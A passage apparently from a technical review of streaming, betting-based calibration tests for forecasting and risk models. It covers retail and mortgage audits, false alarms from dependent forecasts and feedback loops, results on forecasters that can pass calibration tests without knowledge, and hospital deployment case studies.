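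In practice, the auditor may have a dozen features and not know which ones matter. Antonov and colleagues make the stake a weighted sum of the features. For example, with a constant of 0.05 and a weight of -0.10 on promotions, the stake is 0.05 on ordinary days and -0.05 on promotion days, so the auditor bets in opposite directions on the two. After each outcome, an online learning algorithm updates the weights to those that would have earned the most so far, with a penalty on large weights. A cap on the weights keeps any single outcome from reducing the wealth by more than half. The learned weights also show which features expose the fault.

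They prove that such a test eventually rejects with probability 1 if some fixed set of weights has a steady advantage, and they bound the expected waiting time. The bound does not require independent outcomes, but it is far too loose for planning. In the example, it is at least 80,000 days.

To check the false-alarm probability, Antonov and colleagues simulated 1,000 series of daily sales counts, each 1,460 days long. They issued quantile forecasts from the true distribution at every level from 1 to 99 percent, so any rejection was a false alarm. The rejection rates were consistent with the nominal 5 percent for each set of features. With 1,000 series, a true rate of 5 percent could by chance produce an observed rate as high as about 6.6 percent, so the experiment would have revealed any large excess.

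Antonov and colleagues then tested Chronos-2, a general-purpose forecasting model from 2025, on sales records from 1,115 shops of the drugstore chain Rossmann. For quantiles near the middle of the distribution, audits that used no features rarely rejected, while audits that used the promotions calendar, or whether the day was a Saturday, rejected far more often. On 500 of the simulated series, where they could choose what drove sales, promotions and prices gave the strongest evidence against the model. Bets that used features also rejected more often than an earlier betting test that was designed for banks' loss forecasts and uses no features.

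A test that uses all the features has more weights to learn, so a test that uses only the best feature can reject sooner. To avoid extra false alarms from trying the features one by one, Antonov and colleagues also split the starting wealth equally among gamblers who use one feature each, and test their total wealth. A rejection is then evidence against calibration relative to all the features together.

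A rejection by a promotion-aware test is serious for a shop that decides how much to order before a promotion, but may not matter to a head office that only needs correct coverage over the whole year. The operator therefore has to choose the test's features based on the decisions the forecasts inform.

### Mortgages: a wrong level or a wrong slope

When interest rates fall, many homeowners refinance and repay their old mortgages early. A model that predicts these prepayments may then misjudge how many borrowers will prepay but still rank them correctly by how likely they are to do so. Correcting this error requires only a shift in the calibration intercept. If the model also ranks borrowers incorrectly, the relation between scores and outcomes has changed, and a new model may be needed. Xu designed separate tests for these two errors.

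The slope test takes the number of prepayments in each month as given and uses only which loans prepaid. Suppose the model gives one loan a 4 percent chance of prepaying this month and another a 1 percent chance, and we learn that exactly one of them prepaid. The model's odds for the two loans differ by a factor of 4.1, so if the calibration slope is 1, there is an 80 percent chance that the first loan was the one that prepaid. If the slope is 0.5, the factor shrinks to its square root, 2.0, and the chance is 67 percent. If a refinancing wave triples the odds for both loans, the 80 and 67 percent figures stay the same.

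The same principle applies to thousands of loans. If *m* of them prepay, the probability that they are a particular set of *m* loans is proportional to the product of those loans' stated odds, each raised to the power of the slope. The intercept cancels out. The gambler bets against the lowest acceptable slope by backing a lower one. In the example, backing a slope of 0.5 against a slope of 1 multiplies her wealth by 0.83 if the first loan prepaid and by 1.69 if the second did.

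This also removes one kind of dependence. A fall in interest rates affects many borrowers at once, so their outcomes are not independent. But if it multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, it affects only the intercept, and the slope test remains valid.

Xu used records from Freddie Mac, a company that buys US home loans from lenders. They cover 1.3 million loans and 69.3 million loan-months from 1999 to 2025. Xu retrained one model every January on the preceding ten years of data ("maintained") and left others unchanged after a particular year ("frozen"). Each month, the monitor received the scores and outcomes of 20,000 loans.

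The threshold for the streaming test came from an initial fixed window, January 2001 to December 2003, in which the estimated slope was 0.759. Xu took the lower end of the slope's 95 percent confidence interval, 0.746, and subtracted a tolerance of 0.10 chosen in advance. The streaming test's null hypothesis was therefore that the slope is at least 0.646. Using the lower end of the interval allows for error in the initial estimate, which the streaming test otherwise treats as exact.

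The model's predictions were already too extreme at the start, since a slope of 0.759 is well below 1. As in Farran's monitor, the aim was to detect deterioration rather than certify calibration. For the level, however, Xu used the model's own probabilities as the standard and allowed the intercept to vary by 0.10 in either direction, or about 10 percent in the odds.

The table gives the first alarms from January 2016 to August 2025, the period that Xu held out until the analysis was fixed. The frozen model was last trained in 2015.

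| Monitor | Maintained model | Frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| Level outside its tolerance | January 2018 | January 2018 |
| Slope below 0.646 | no alarm | no alarm |
| Slope has changed | August 2019 (up) | April 2018 (down) |

The level was wrong for much of the period. The level statistic stayed above its threshold in 69 of the 116 months for the maintained model and in 70 for the frozen one. This test assumes a slope of 1, so a slope error may have contributed to its alarms. The frozen model's slope changed but stayed acceptable. Fitted to the whole holdout, it was 0.760, with a band from 0.740 to 0.778. Based on these results, a bank should have corrected the level in early 2018 and had no urgent reason to replace the model.

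The third monitor starts a new confidence sequence every month. Each sequence gives the range of slopes that the data since its start have not ruled out, and the monitor raises an alarm when no slope lies in all the ranges. This rule guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 months, which is weak protection over 116 months. But when Xu resampled the outcomes with a constant slope of 0.759, only about 4 percent of the maintained model's runs and 2 percent of the frozen model's gave any alarm.

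The upward alarm for the maintained model is harder to interpret. The range based on August 2019 alone had a lower end of 0.932, just above the upper end of the range started in April 2017, which was 0.916. But the average fitted slope fell from 0.954 before the alarm to 0.927 from then on. Xu ran this monitor as a supplementary analysis, which is another reason for caution. It is therefore more cautious to read the alarm as the result of one unusual month than as a lasting improvement.

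Xu predicted in the preregistered plan that a version of the slope test that restarts would raise an alarm on the frozen model during the holdout, but it did not. Xu also chose the version without restarts as the main slope test only after seeing the results. That choice does not affect the conclusion for the holdout, where neither version raised an alarm on either model, but it makes the slope test's record over the earlier years less convincing.

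Ignoring the level also makes the slope test slower. In simulations where the slope fell from 1 to 0.55 over a year, the restarting slope test took a median of 45 months to detect the fall, while a CUSUM chart of the scores took 16. But the chart also raised an alarm in 81 percent of runs where only the level had changed. A bank that uses the chart will learn of a problem sooner, but often won't know whether the slope or the level has changed.

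The replay also shows why the AUC, which banks often track on dashboards, is hard to interpret. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen loan that prepaid had a higher score than a randomly chosen loan that did not. Xu kept the actual loans and monthly counts, redrew which loans prepaid using a constant slope, and recalculated the AUC. This reproduced 78 percent of the variance in the maintained model's monthly AUC from 2004 to 2015, and 70 percent in the holdout. Most of the AUC's movement can therefore be explained without a change in the slope.

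A single slope can hide differences between groups of loans. For the maintained model in 2011–2015, the fitted slope was 0.762 for loans made in 2006–07 and 1.103 for loans made in 1999–2001. Correcting the overall slope multiplies both figures by the same factor, so it cannot bring both to 1.

### Where the fixed and streaming verdicts differed

Grob and colleagues' one-month forecasts allow the fairest comparison between the two kinds of test, because PIT values from calibrated one-step forecasts are independent, as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test requires. Eight models for each of three economies make 24 cases. At the 1 percent level, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects four, and the streaming test rejects those four and another 17. Only the Swiss no-change, ARIMA and factor models pass both. Chance can hardly explain the difference, since 24 calibrated forecasts would cause at most 0.24 false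 alarms on average.

The two tests gave the same result when a fault was lasting and large in the middle of the distribution, as with the random forests. Their results differed when the fault was brief, changed direction or lay mainly in the tails. For brief or reversing faults, the different results do not contradict each other, because forecasts can be miscalibrated for two years and still look calibrated over the whole record.

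One of Xu's models, a logistic regression, had a similar history. It crossed the slope test's threshold in May 2007, when an analyst monitoring it would have sent it for review. An analyst looking back from 2015 would have passed it, because its slope fitted to all the data from 2004 to 2015 was 0.788, well above 0.646. That slope describes the average quality of the forecasts over 12 years, but the 2007 result was more useful to anyone who had to rely on the model at the time.

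At longer horizons, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test sometimes rejects calibration when the streaming test does not. For the US no-change forecast twelve months ahead, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value is 0.003, while the streaming test's wealth peaked at about 40, below the 5 percent threshold of about 135. The formal rule averages the separate peaks of the 12 series, and that average can be higher. Neither result is reliable. The p-value is too small because the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test ignores the overlap between forecast periods. The streaming test allows for the overlap but has little power with only about 38 outcomes in each series.

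The streaming test also failed to detect a fault that counting reveals. If the last 20 inflation rates formed a calibrated ensemble, the next one would fall outside their range in 2 cases out of 21, or 9.5 percent. For euro area forecasts one month ahead, the outcome fell outside the range 46 percent of the time, yet the gambler's wealth never rose above 1. This may be because inflation rises and falls in long spells. After many months in which the outcome exceeded all 20 earlier rates, the gambler has learned to bet on the top rank. She then loses most of her money when inflation turns and the bottom rank becomes common. An operator who also plotted the rank histogram would have seen the problem immediately.

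## Stress tests of the guarantee: dependent data, feedback and forecasters that adapt to the test

In the replays, nobody acted on the alarms, and the forecasts did not depend on the test. After deployment, an alarm may trigger retraining, doctors may treat patients flagged by a model, and a vendor may adjust its forecasts to pass the test. Each of these can change what an alarm, or the lack of one, means.

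### An alarm in every run

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested a monitor that controls a predictor while the predictor learns. They used three general-purpose forecasting models with frozen weights, each predicting the next 96 values of a series. A small adapter corrected these forecasts, using a Kalman filter to update its estimates after each new outcome. The monitor scored each error relative to its expected size, converted the score into a conformal p-value using the previous 250 scores, and bet against the p-values being uniform. When the wealth from these bets reached 20, the monitor declared a drift, changed the adapter's settings for 50 steps to make it respond more strongly to new data, and reset the wealth to 1.

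Han and Qu ran three versions of this system on recorded transformer temperatures, weather, electricity use and traffic, without injecting any errors. Each of the 135 runs raised between 18 and 1,340 alarms. If the scores had been exchangeable, Ville's inequality would have capped the expected number of runs with an alarm at about seven. The betting code did not cause the excess, because it raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs when Han and Qu fed it independent synthetic scores.

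Some of the alarms in these 135 runs may have been responses to genuine changes, since Han and Qu do not claim that the real streams were stationary. The runs therefore do not show a false-alarm rate of 100 percent. A control with no drift provides cleaner evidence. Han and Qu generated data from a fixed smooth pattern plus independent noise and passed it through the full pipeline, so that the scores came from the adapter's own errors. Each of the 60 runs raised 33 to 42 alarms.

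The alarms also made the adapter's errors larger. During one stretch of the weather data, the errors were already unusually large, and the monitor raised a new alarm every 5 to 10 steps. Each alarm renewed the adapter's stronger response before the last one had worn off, so the adapter was overreacting to every observation when an extreme one arrived. With one of the three forecasting models, the squared error at that step was about 115,500, compared with 9,800 for the same adapter without a monitor. With the other two, the errors grew so large that the experiment's safety limit stopped all six runs.

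Most of the damage came from the part of the response that multiplied the adapter's estimate of its own uncertainty by four at each alarm. That step alone reproduced the failure, while temporarily increasing the adapter's noise setting alone did not.

### Overlapping forecasts

Two months later, *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced the alarms in the drift-free control to the adapter's estimate of the noise in the data, which started too high and took time to settle. As the estimate fell, the same errors looked larger relative to it, so each new score tended to exceed most of the previous 250, which the monitor flagged as drift. Versions that learned the noise level raised alarms in 60 of 60 runs, and versions that held it fixed did so in 1 to 3. But on the real streams, all 45 runs still raised alarms when the noise level was held fixed.

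A more general cause is that the forecasts overlap. A forecast of the next 96 hours and one issued an hour later share 95 of their 96 outcomes, so their errors are nearly the same. Han and colleagues prove that, even for a perfect forecaster with independent noise, scores *k* steps apart have correlation (96 − *k*)/96, which is about 0.99 for neighbouring scores and zero for scores 96 steps apart. The scores are therefore not exchangeable, since every pair in an exchangeable sequence has the same correlation.

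To isolate this effect, they simulated a forecaster who knows the truth and changed only whether successive forecasts shared noise. The table shows the results next to those for real data. All rows use the textbook version of the test, which keeps every earlier score and never resets the wealth.

| Scores given to the test | Runs in which the wealth reached 20 |
|---|---|
| Perfect forecaster, fresh noise for every forecast | 2–3 of 60 |
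| Perfect forecaster, noise shared between overlapping forecasts | 58–59 of 60 |
| Adapter's errors on real streams | 180 of 180 |
| Frozen models' errors on real streams, no adapter | 39 or 45 of 45, depending on the scaling |

The last row shows that the failure can occur without learning. Overlap does not fully explain it either. When Han and colleagues scored one forecast horizon at a time, so that no two scores shared an outcome, the wealth still reached 20 in 21 to 90 of the 90 runs, depending on the horizon. Real forecast errors tend to persist, and electricity errors also follow a weekly cycle.

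### Repairs that did not work

The main experiments gave the adapter all 96 outcomes at once, before they would have been available in practice. Delaying each outcome until it would have arrived prevented most of the runaway errors, but every run still raised alarms. Raising the threshold from 20 to a million did not stop the alarms in any of 90 runs. Han and Qu also replayed the p-values through e-detectors, which guarantee a minimum average time between false alarms, and these raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold they tried.

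A low alarm count on its own is poor evidence that a monitor works. With a betting strategy that gains mainly from very small p-values, the monitor crossed the threshold in only 5 of 90 runs, close to the 4.5 that the guarantee allows. But the count was low because the strategy lost nearly all its wealth. Well into each run, log wealth was more than 10,000 below the threshold, so the monitor could hardly have detected a real failure soon afterwards.

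Using only every 96th score helped more. In the saved records, the wealth then reached 20 in 3 to 4 percent of cases, compared with 63 to 67 percent for the same number of consecutive scores. This spacing restores the guarantee for a perfect forecaster with independent noise, but not for real errors, because errors 96 steps apart may still be related.

An adapter can also hide a real change from the test that monitors its errors. Han and colleagues introduced a lasting shift and ran an e-detector on the errors of both the frozen model and the adapter. Within 960 steps, the detector raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs on the frozen model's errors but in none on the adapter's, because the adapter had adjusted to the shift. Better forecasts did not make up for the missed alarms, since with realistically delayed outcomes the adapter was less accurate than the frozen model in 29 of 30 comparisons.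 An operator who adapts a model should keep the frozen version running alongside it, both to detect shifts and to check whether adapting improves the forecasts.

### Tests of stability and tests of stated probabilities

Ville's inequality limits alarms only when the null hypothesis is true. In these experiments the null hypothesis was false even when nothing had gone wrong, so the inequality did not fail. PITMonitor and WATCH rely on versions of the same assumption.

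A test of stated probabilities does not assume exchangeability or independence, so dependence alone cannot cause extra false alarms. Retraining on past outcomes cannot cause them either, because each forecast is still fixed before its own outcome. The test needs a fixed order of moves, which *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer) describes as a game. The forecaster announces a probability, a sceptic bets, and then the outcome appears.

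For one-step forecasts, the two kinds of test differ only when the predictor is miscalibrated. Calibrated one-step forecasts have independent PIT values, so PITMonitor's guarantee holds for them too. But PITMonitor is also supposed to raise no alarm when a predictor has always been miscalibrated in the same way, and in that case the guarantee may not hold. Suppose an inflation model has always lagged behind actual inflation. Its PIT values are close to 1 for months while inflation rises and close to 0 while it falls. PITMonitor may report a change even though the model's fault is the same as before.

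For forecasts many steps ahead, even a perfect predictor has dependent errors, so a stability test can fail however good the forecasts are. A test of stated probabilities can still work if the operator splits the outcomes into interleaved series. Han and Qu's data would give 96 series with about 135 to 540 outcomes each, and the threshold for an immediate alarm would be about 248. The forecasting system would also have to output probabilities, not just point forecasts.

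### Outcomes known too early or recorded selectively

A test of stated probabilities can still go wrong if the gambler learns something about an outcome before betting on it. This happens easily in a replay, because the outcomes are already in the file. Suppose a hospital's database stores only the latest version of each patient's record. The field "number of admissions" then includes the readmission the model was meant to predict, and a gambler who uses it will make money even against a perfect forecaster. The operator has to save the information as it stood when the forecast went out. Overlapping horizons cause a similar error if the gambler treats open bets as if they had settled one at a time.

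The delay in recording an outcome can also depend on the outcome itself. Suppose a model correctly gives patients a 20 percent risk of readmission within 30 days. The hospital records a readmission on the day it happens, but must wait 30 days to record "not readmitted". In the first month, every recorded outcome is therefore a readmission. A gambler who bets on 25 percent multiplies her wealth by 1.25 each time, and her wealth passes 20 at the 14th readmission. To prevent this, the operator should settle every bet at the same interval after the forecast, even if the outcome is known sooner.

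Selection before the outcome is less harmful. If doctors consult a model only for difficult patients, the test is valid, but it checks calibration only for those patients. The problem is harder when the forecast helps decide which outcomes are observed. Doctors have long known a version of this as verification bias, where a patient who screens negative never gets the biopsy that would show whether the screening test was right.

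### When a warning changes the outcome

Suppose a model correctly gives a group of patients a 40 percent risk of readmission under usual care. The hospital then arranges a follow-up visit for everyone with a forecast above 30 percent, and the visits halve the risk. Now 20 percent of the group is readmitted, but the forecast is still 40 percent, and a gambler who bets on 20 percent reaches a wealth of 20 after about 33 patients on average. The alarm is correct, because the forecasts no longer match the readmission rate. But if the hospital recalibrates the model in response, the forecast falls to 20 percent, the visits stop, and the risk returns to 40 percent.

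van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove a general result of this kind. In their setting, doctors used to treat either everyone or no one, and now treat according to a model that uses one yes/no feature. A model that was calibrated on the old data stays calibrated after deployment only if, for each group of patients, either the treatment did not change or it makes no difference. A model that passes both before and after deployment has therefore not improved anyone's treatment. The proof covers only this simple setting, and van Amsterdam and colleagues leave more complicated features and earlier treatment policies to future work.

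Miscalibration after deployment can therefore indicate benefit or harm. In one example from van Amsterdam and colleagues, a hospital reserves radiotherapy for cancer patients with slow-growing tumours because a model predicts that they will live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds it from the patients it would have helped. These patients die sooner, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart and raises the model's AUC. A calibration test would raise an alarm, since fewer of the untreated patients survive than the model predicted. The direction of the error suggests harm, but other changes at the hospital could have produced the same error. To measure the model's effect, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen care providers and not to others.

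### Monitoring the patients nobody treated

If the model is meant to predict risk under usual care, the operator can check it on patients who received only usual care. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) gives two conditions under which this works.

The simpler condition is that, among patients with the same forecast, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. If other recorded information also influences the decision, the test must account for it. Suppose half the patients with a forecast of 20 percent look well and have a 10 percent risk, and the other half look ill and have a 30 percent risk. If doctors treat the ones who look ill and nobody records this impression, the condition fails, and only 10 percent of the untreated patients will have the event. A gambler who bets on 10 percent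 would need about 82 patients on average to reject forecasts that were right for the whole group.

The alternative condition allows such hidden selection as long as the bias it causes stays constant. The bias then cancels when the operator compares today's untreated patients with last year's. This comparison can detect a change in calibration, but it can't show that the forecasts were calibrated in the first place. It also fails if doctors change how they choose patients for treatment. In one simulation, such a shift happened at the same time as the deterioration, masked part of it, and reduced the test's power by 30 percent.

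Even when the test is valid, treatment can remove the most informative cases. Feng and colleagues simulated doctors who treat nearly everyone with a forecast above 50 percent. When the model deteriorated mainly for high-risk patients, detection took much longer than with doctors who ignored the model, because few high-risk patients were left untreated. When the model deteriorated as much for low-risk patients as for high-risk ones, the doctors' trust in the model had little effect on detection time.

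Feng and colleagues also replayed their monitor on a model that predicts nausea after surgery, using records of 2,434 patients. The monitor raised an alarm in late 2020 for a version trained on data up to May 2019 and then left unchanged. The test statistic had been rising since May 2020. The pandemic had changed both the mix of patients and the use of anti-nausea drugs. The monitor raised no alarm for a version that was retrained after every ten patients. Feng and colleagues used 40 percent of the patients for retraining and 60 percent for monitoring, which left less data for the test, and they allowed a false-alarm probability of 20 percent.

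A hospital can also correct for treatment by weighting. If patients of some type had a 10 percent chance of getting a follow-up visit, each one who got it counts ten times, to represent the nine who did not. When doctors nearly always follow the model, a few patients can get very large weights and dominate the result. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compared weighted monitors with others in a simulation of a readmission model that predicted separate risks with and without a follow-up visit.

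A monitor that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest to detect deterioration when the model got worse for everyone, partly because the measured share of correct warnings had already dropped when the model was deployed. In other scenarios it was among the slowest. Of the monitors that allowed for treatment, the most powerful checked whether the stated risks were too extreme in any subgroup. It needs no weights, but unless the hospital randomises treatment, the recorded information must explain who gets treated.

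Randomising treatment sped up detection only when the deterioration affected patients who got a follow-up visit, because doctors rarely arranged one on their own. It slowed detection when the deterioration affected patients without one. A hospital considering randomisation should therefore first check which outcomes it has too few of. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of such feedback effects, lists a method designed to tell whether a model's own predictions or some outside cause changed the data.

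### Passing without knowledge

Besides raising misleading alarms, a calibration test can pass a forecaster who knows nothing about the outcomes. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can be calibrated in the long run on every possible sequence of yes/no outcomes. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, state that this forecaster succeeds with probability 1 over the random draws, for any sequence that does not depend on those draws.

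Alvaro Sandroni and others later extended this to all tests that use only the forecasts issued and the outcomes seen, and that rarely reject a correct forecaster. When such a test reaches its verdict after a finite record, the result follows from a minimax theorem in game theory. Whatever process generates the outcomes, a forecaster who knew it would pass with, say, 95 percent probability. The theorem then implies that a single random method of choosing forecasts passes with a probability as close to 95 percent as one likes for every process.

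Vovk, Takemura and Shafer give a version for betting tests that needs no random device. In each round, the sceptic announces a stake *S*(*p*) for every forecast *p* the forecaster might issue, and the forecaster then chooses *p*. The sceptic's wealth changes by

*S*(*p*) · (*y* − *p*).

If *S*(*p*) is zero for some *p*, the forecaster announces that *p* and the wealth stays the same. If *S* is positive everywhere, the forecaster announces 1, and since *y* − 1 is never positive, the wealth cannot grow. If *S* is negative everywhere, the forecaster announces 0, and again the wealth cannot grow. If *S* is continuous, one of these cases must apply, so the sceptic never gains. *Predictions as statements and decisions* gives a similar result for more general outcomes.

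In a real monitor, the gambler bets after seeing the forecast. But a vendor who knows her betting rule and has the same records can calculate what she would stake on any forecast, as if it had seen her bets first. Suppose past outcomes have convinced her that events in some group happen 25 percent of the time. She would bet that a forecast of 20 percent is too low and that one of 30 percent is too high. The vendor can pass the test by adopting her estimate and announcing 25 percent, which leaves her nothing to bet on.

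The value of such a pass depends on how demanding the bets are. If the gambler checks only whether forecasts are right on average, the vendor can forecast 0 percent until an event occurs, then 100 percent until one fails to occur, and keep alternating this way. Overestimates and underestimates cancel, so the total error never exceeds 1. After 1,000 cases the average forecast is within 0.1 percentage points of the observed frequency, even though the individual forecasts are useless. If she also bets separately on each level of forecast, she can detect the trick because events forecast at 0 percent sometimes happen.

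The guarantee also fails for a forecaster that doesn't randomise if the gambler's stake can jump at some forecast. Suppose it rains whenever the forecast is below 50 percent and stays dry otherwise. Every forecast is then on the wrong side, and a gambler with separate bets above and below 50 percent will get rich. Vovk and colleagues' forecaster withstands continuous bets by moving ever closer to 50 percent, where forecasts on either side, such as 49.99 and 50.01, get nearly the same stake. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) shows that even a randomised forecaster will fail some test if its forecasts are rounded to a fixed number of digits, so passing every test requires ever-increasing precision.

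Olszewski and Sandroni constructed a test that no random strategy can pass on all sequences, but it is hardly practical because the forecaster must state in advance what it would predict after every possible history. This violates the prequential principle, and a vendor that retrains its model every week could not do it. They also claim only that any ignorant forecaster would fail the test on some sequences, not that it is likely to fail.

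### Secret labels and richer bets

All these strategies depend on seeing outcomes while still forecasting. A fixed validation set with secret labels prevents this, because the vendor must submit every forecast before seeing any label. Suppose the event rate in a set of 1,000 cases is either 20 or 60 percent, and the vendor does not know which. No set of forecasts can pass a reasonable test of the average at both rates, but on a stream the vendor would soon learn the rate from the outcomes. A vendor that knows the overall rate can still pass a fixed-set test by repeating that rate, unless the test also checks subgroups. The protection also weakens once the vendor learns its results and can submit again.

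On a stream, the operator can use richer bets, such as ones whose stake depends on the features of each case. A vendor who knows the betting rule and has the same features can still pass, because Vovk and colleagues' strategy works for those bets too. But the vendor's forecasts now have to be right on promotion days as well as ordinary days, or for old patients as well as young ones, so manipulating the test is close to forecasting properly. The survey *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) presents the method as a general recipe for forecasts that satisfy any specified standard of evaluation.

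Bets on features the vendor lacks are harder to neutralise. If only the auditor has the promotions calendar, the vendor can't tell whether she will bet that a forecast is too high or too low. Keeping the choice of test secret also helps, but only to a limited extent. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that even if the auditor draws the test at random, a vendor who knows the odds can pass with high probability. But no single strategy can pass all such tests, and for some tests, manipulation takes an impractical amount of computing.

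The operator can also compare the vendor with a rival forecaster. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes an earlier test that checks several forecasters together, on the occasions when each of them gave a particular forecast. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities always passes, whatever the others do. When such a forecaster takes part, an ignorant one can pass only in a set of situations that is small in a technical sense. The paper's own test uses the likelihood ratio, which amounts to betting on one forecast *q* against another forecast *p*. An operator can bet on a second model's forecasts against the vendor's in the same way, provided the vendor does not see them first. If the vendor only repeats the overall rate and the second model is calibrated and can tell high-risk cases from low-risk ones, the wealth will grow.

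## Observation of deployed systems: hospitals, banks and AI forecasters

Some hospitals and forecasting platforms have published how their predictors performed after validation. These cases show how much calibration real systems lose and how operators look for the loss, but unlike with the planted failures, we don't know when the loss began.

### Four hospital systems after validation

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment. System A predicts transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, System B predicts sepsis, System C supports diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and System D uses CT and MR scans to predict adverse outcomes within 30 days. All four had passed validation, and nobody changed the models, their input definitions or their decision thresholds during the study.

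Each cell of the table gives three values, one at validation, one for the first six months of use and one for the period after that. The AUC measures only how well a system ranks patients by risk.

| System | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.01 / 0.88 / 0.71 | 0.02 / −0.18 / −0.36 | 0.82 / 0.81 / 0.78 |
| B | 0.99 / 0.86 / 0.69 | 0.01 / −0.21 / −0.41 | 0.80 / 0.79 / 0.75 |
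| C | 1.02 / 0.93 / 0.85 | −0.01 / −0.09 / −0.17 | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.82 |
| D | 1.03 / 0.95 / 0.89 | 0.00 / −0.08 / −0.19 | 0.86 / 0.83 / 0.79 |

System A's final values indicate a large calibration error. If the slope and intercept come from a single regression, patients with a stated risk of 80 percent had an actual risk of about 65 percent, and those with a stated risk of 5 percent had one of about 8 percent. The system still ranked patients nearly as well as before, but a ward that escalates care above a fixed risk would escalate the wrong number of them.

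Over the first three months, the calibration slope fell by 0.08 on average (95 percent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.11), while the AUC fell by 0.01 (0.00 to 0.02). The sizes of these drops can't be compared directly because the two measures are on different scales, but the loss of calibration was already statistically clear when the loss of ranking ability was not. System D was the exception. Its AUC fell by 0.03 in the first six months and by 0.07 in the end, so a hospital that tracked only the AUC would have noticed a problem there, but would have learned of the problems in A and B late.

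The confidence intervals may be too narrow. System A made about 12 forecasts per patient and System B about 16, and forecasts for the same patient tend to be right or wrong together. If the bootstrap resampled individual forecasts instead of patients, it treated these correlated forecasts as independent.

Kopanitsa excluded any systems that the organisation had retrained or given new thresholds, so the table shows what happens without such updates. Some of the drift in A and B may be a sign of success, since warnings that lead to effective treatment make high forecasts look too high.

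Kopanitsa looked for causes by comparing changes in each system's calibration slope with other changes. In all four systems, the slope was lower when more inputs were missing, with standardised coefficients between −0.21 and −0.42. The coefficients for shifts in patient demographics were between −0.03 and −0.06, and none was distinguishable from zero. In systems A and B, the missing inputs were mostly recent vital signs, laboratory results still pending when the model ran, and unfinished documentation.

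This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the coefficients suggest. Two quantities that both get steadily worse for two years will be correlated whether or not one causes the other. The pooled analysis includes a time trend, but that corrects only for linear trends. The sample is also small, since four systems over at most 24 months give fewer than 100 monthly observations. Still, a hospital can count missing inputs immediately, while the outcomes for System C took two to eight weeks to arrive. A rise in missing inputs is therefore a reasonable trigger for an investigation, although it doesn't establish that calibration has worsened.

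### COVID-19 survival: a change of level

The pandemic produced a faster failure. In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022) studied 34,912 COVID-19 patients at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group. They trained three models to predict whether a patient would be alive after 28 days. They measured calibration with the integrated calibration index (ICI), the average gap between the predicted probabilities and a smooth curve fitted to the outcomes. The ICI is essentially an ECE without bins.

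Their main model, a survival calculator, had an ICI of 0.047 and an AUC of 0.772 on 1,889 validation patients from one hospital. On 25,677 later patients from all 12 hospitals, the AUC was almost the same, at 0.758, but the ICI had risen to 0.119.

Most of this error probably reflects a rise in overall survival, from 77.0 percent among the patients used for development and the first validation to 89.1 percent among the later patients. The difference of 12 percentage points is almost exactly the later ICI. The model still identified the patients at highest risk, but it underestimated survival for nearly everyone.

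To correct the models automatically, Levy and colleagues recalculated the ICI on a sliding window of 2,000 patients, which moved forward 500 patients at a time, and updated a model whenever its ICI exceeded 0.03. The table shows how different kinds of update affected the survival calculator.

| Update when the ICI exceeds 0.03 | ICI | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.758 |
| Intercept only | 0.021 | 0.753 |
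| Intercept and slope | 0.016 | 0.755 |
| All coefficients | 0.014 | 0.749 |

Adjusting one number removed more than 80 percent of the error, and refitting the whole model removed little more. Fully refitting a model built from decision trees lowered its AUC from 0.762 to 0.749. Levy and colleagues therefore chose simple recalibration, which also needs fewer patients. A logistic regression updated at every window ended with a worse ICI (0.024) than one recalibrated only after an alarm (0.015).

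Levy and colleagues chose the window and threshold by searching for settings that performed well, rather than by setting a limit on false alarms. A rough calculation suggests that the threshold was reasonable at this sample size. With 2,000 patients, 11 percent mortality and ten equal bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an estimated ECE of about 0.018 and would rarely exceed 0.03. At a hospital with 500 patients per window, the estimated ECE of such a model would be about 0.035, and the same rule would raise a false alarm most of the time.

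A false alarm here leads to recalibrating two numbers on 2,000 recent patients, which does hardly any harm to a model that was already well calibrated. The same threshold would be harder to defend if each alarm took the model out of use.

### Monthly tracking at Vanderbilt

Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, cite earlier studies in which both regression and machine-learning models deteriorated over time. Most of those studies used registries or research datasets, where inputs can be more complete than they are when a prediction is made. Davis and colleagues then studied the forecasts that two models had issued in the live records system at Vanderbilt University Medical Center.

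LACE+ predicts hospital readmission within 30 days of discharge. For each month from January 2018 to March 2022, Davis and colleagues divided the observed number of readmissions by the number expected from LACE+. The ratio fluctuated without a trend for two and a half years, then may have started to fall in the last year. A falling ratio could mean that the model had become miscalibrated or that the hospital had become better at preventing readmissions. The hospital used LACE+ to judge its quality of care, so recalibrating the model could have hidden a real improvement.

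The ratio is also a crude check, as they point out, because errors in opposite directions cancel.

VSAIL predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. Davis and colleagues tracked how many flagged patients staff would have to screen to find one true case. The monthly median was 19 in the first year and jumped to 136 in February 2021, after the hospital started applying the model to a much broader population. Among the original kind of patients, the figure was still 22. Someone who saw only the jump might have retrained the model, even though it had not changed. The number to screen also depends on how common the outcome is, so it can rise sevenfold even if every stated probability is right.

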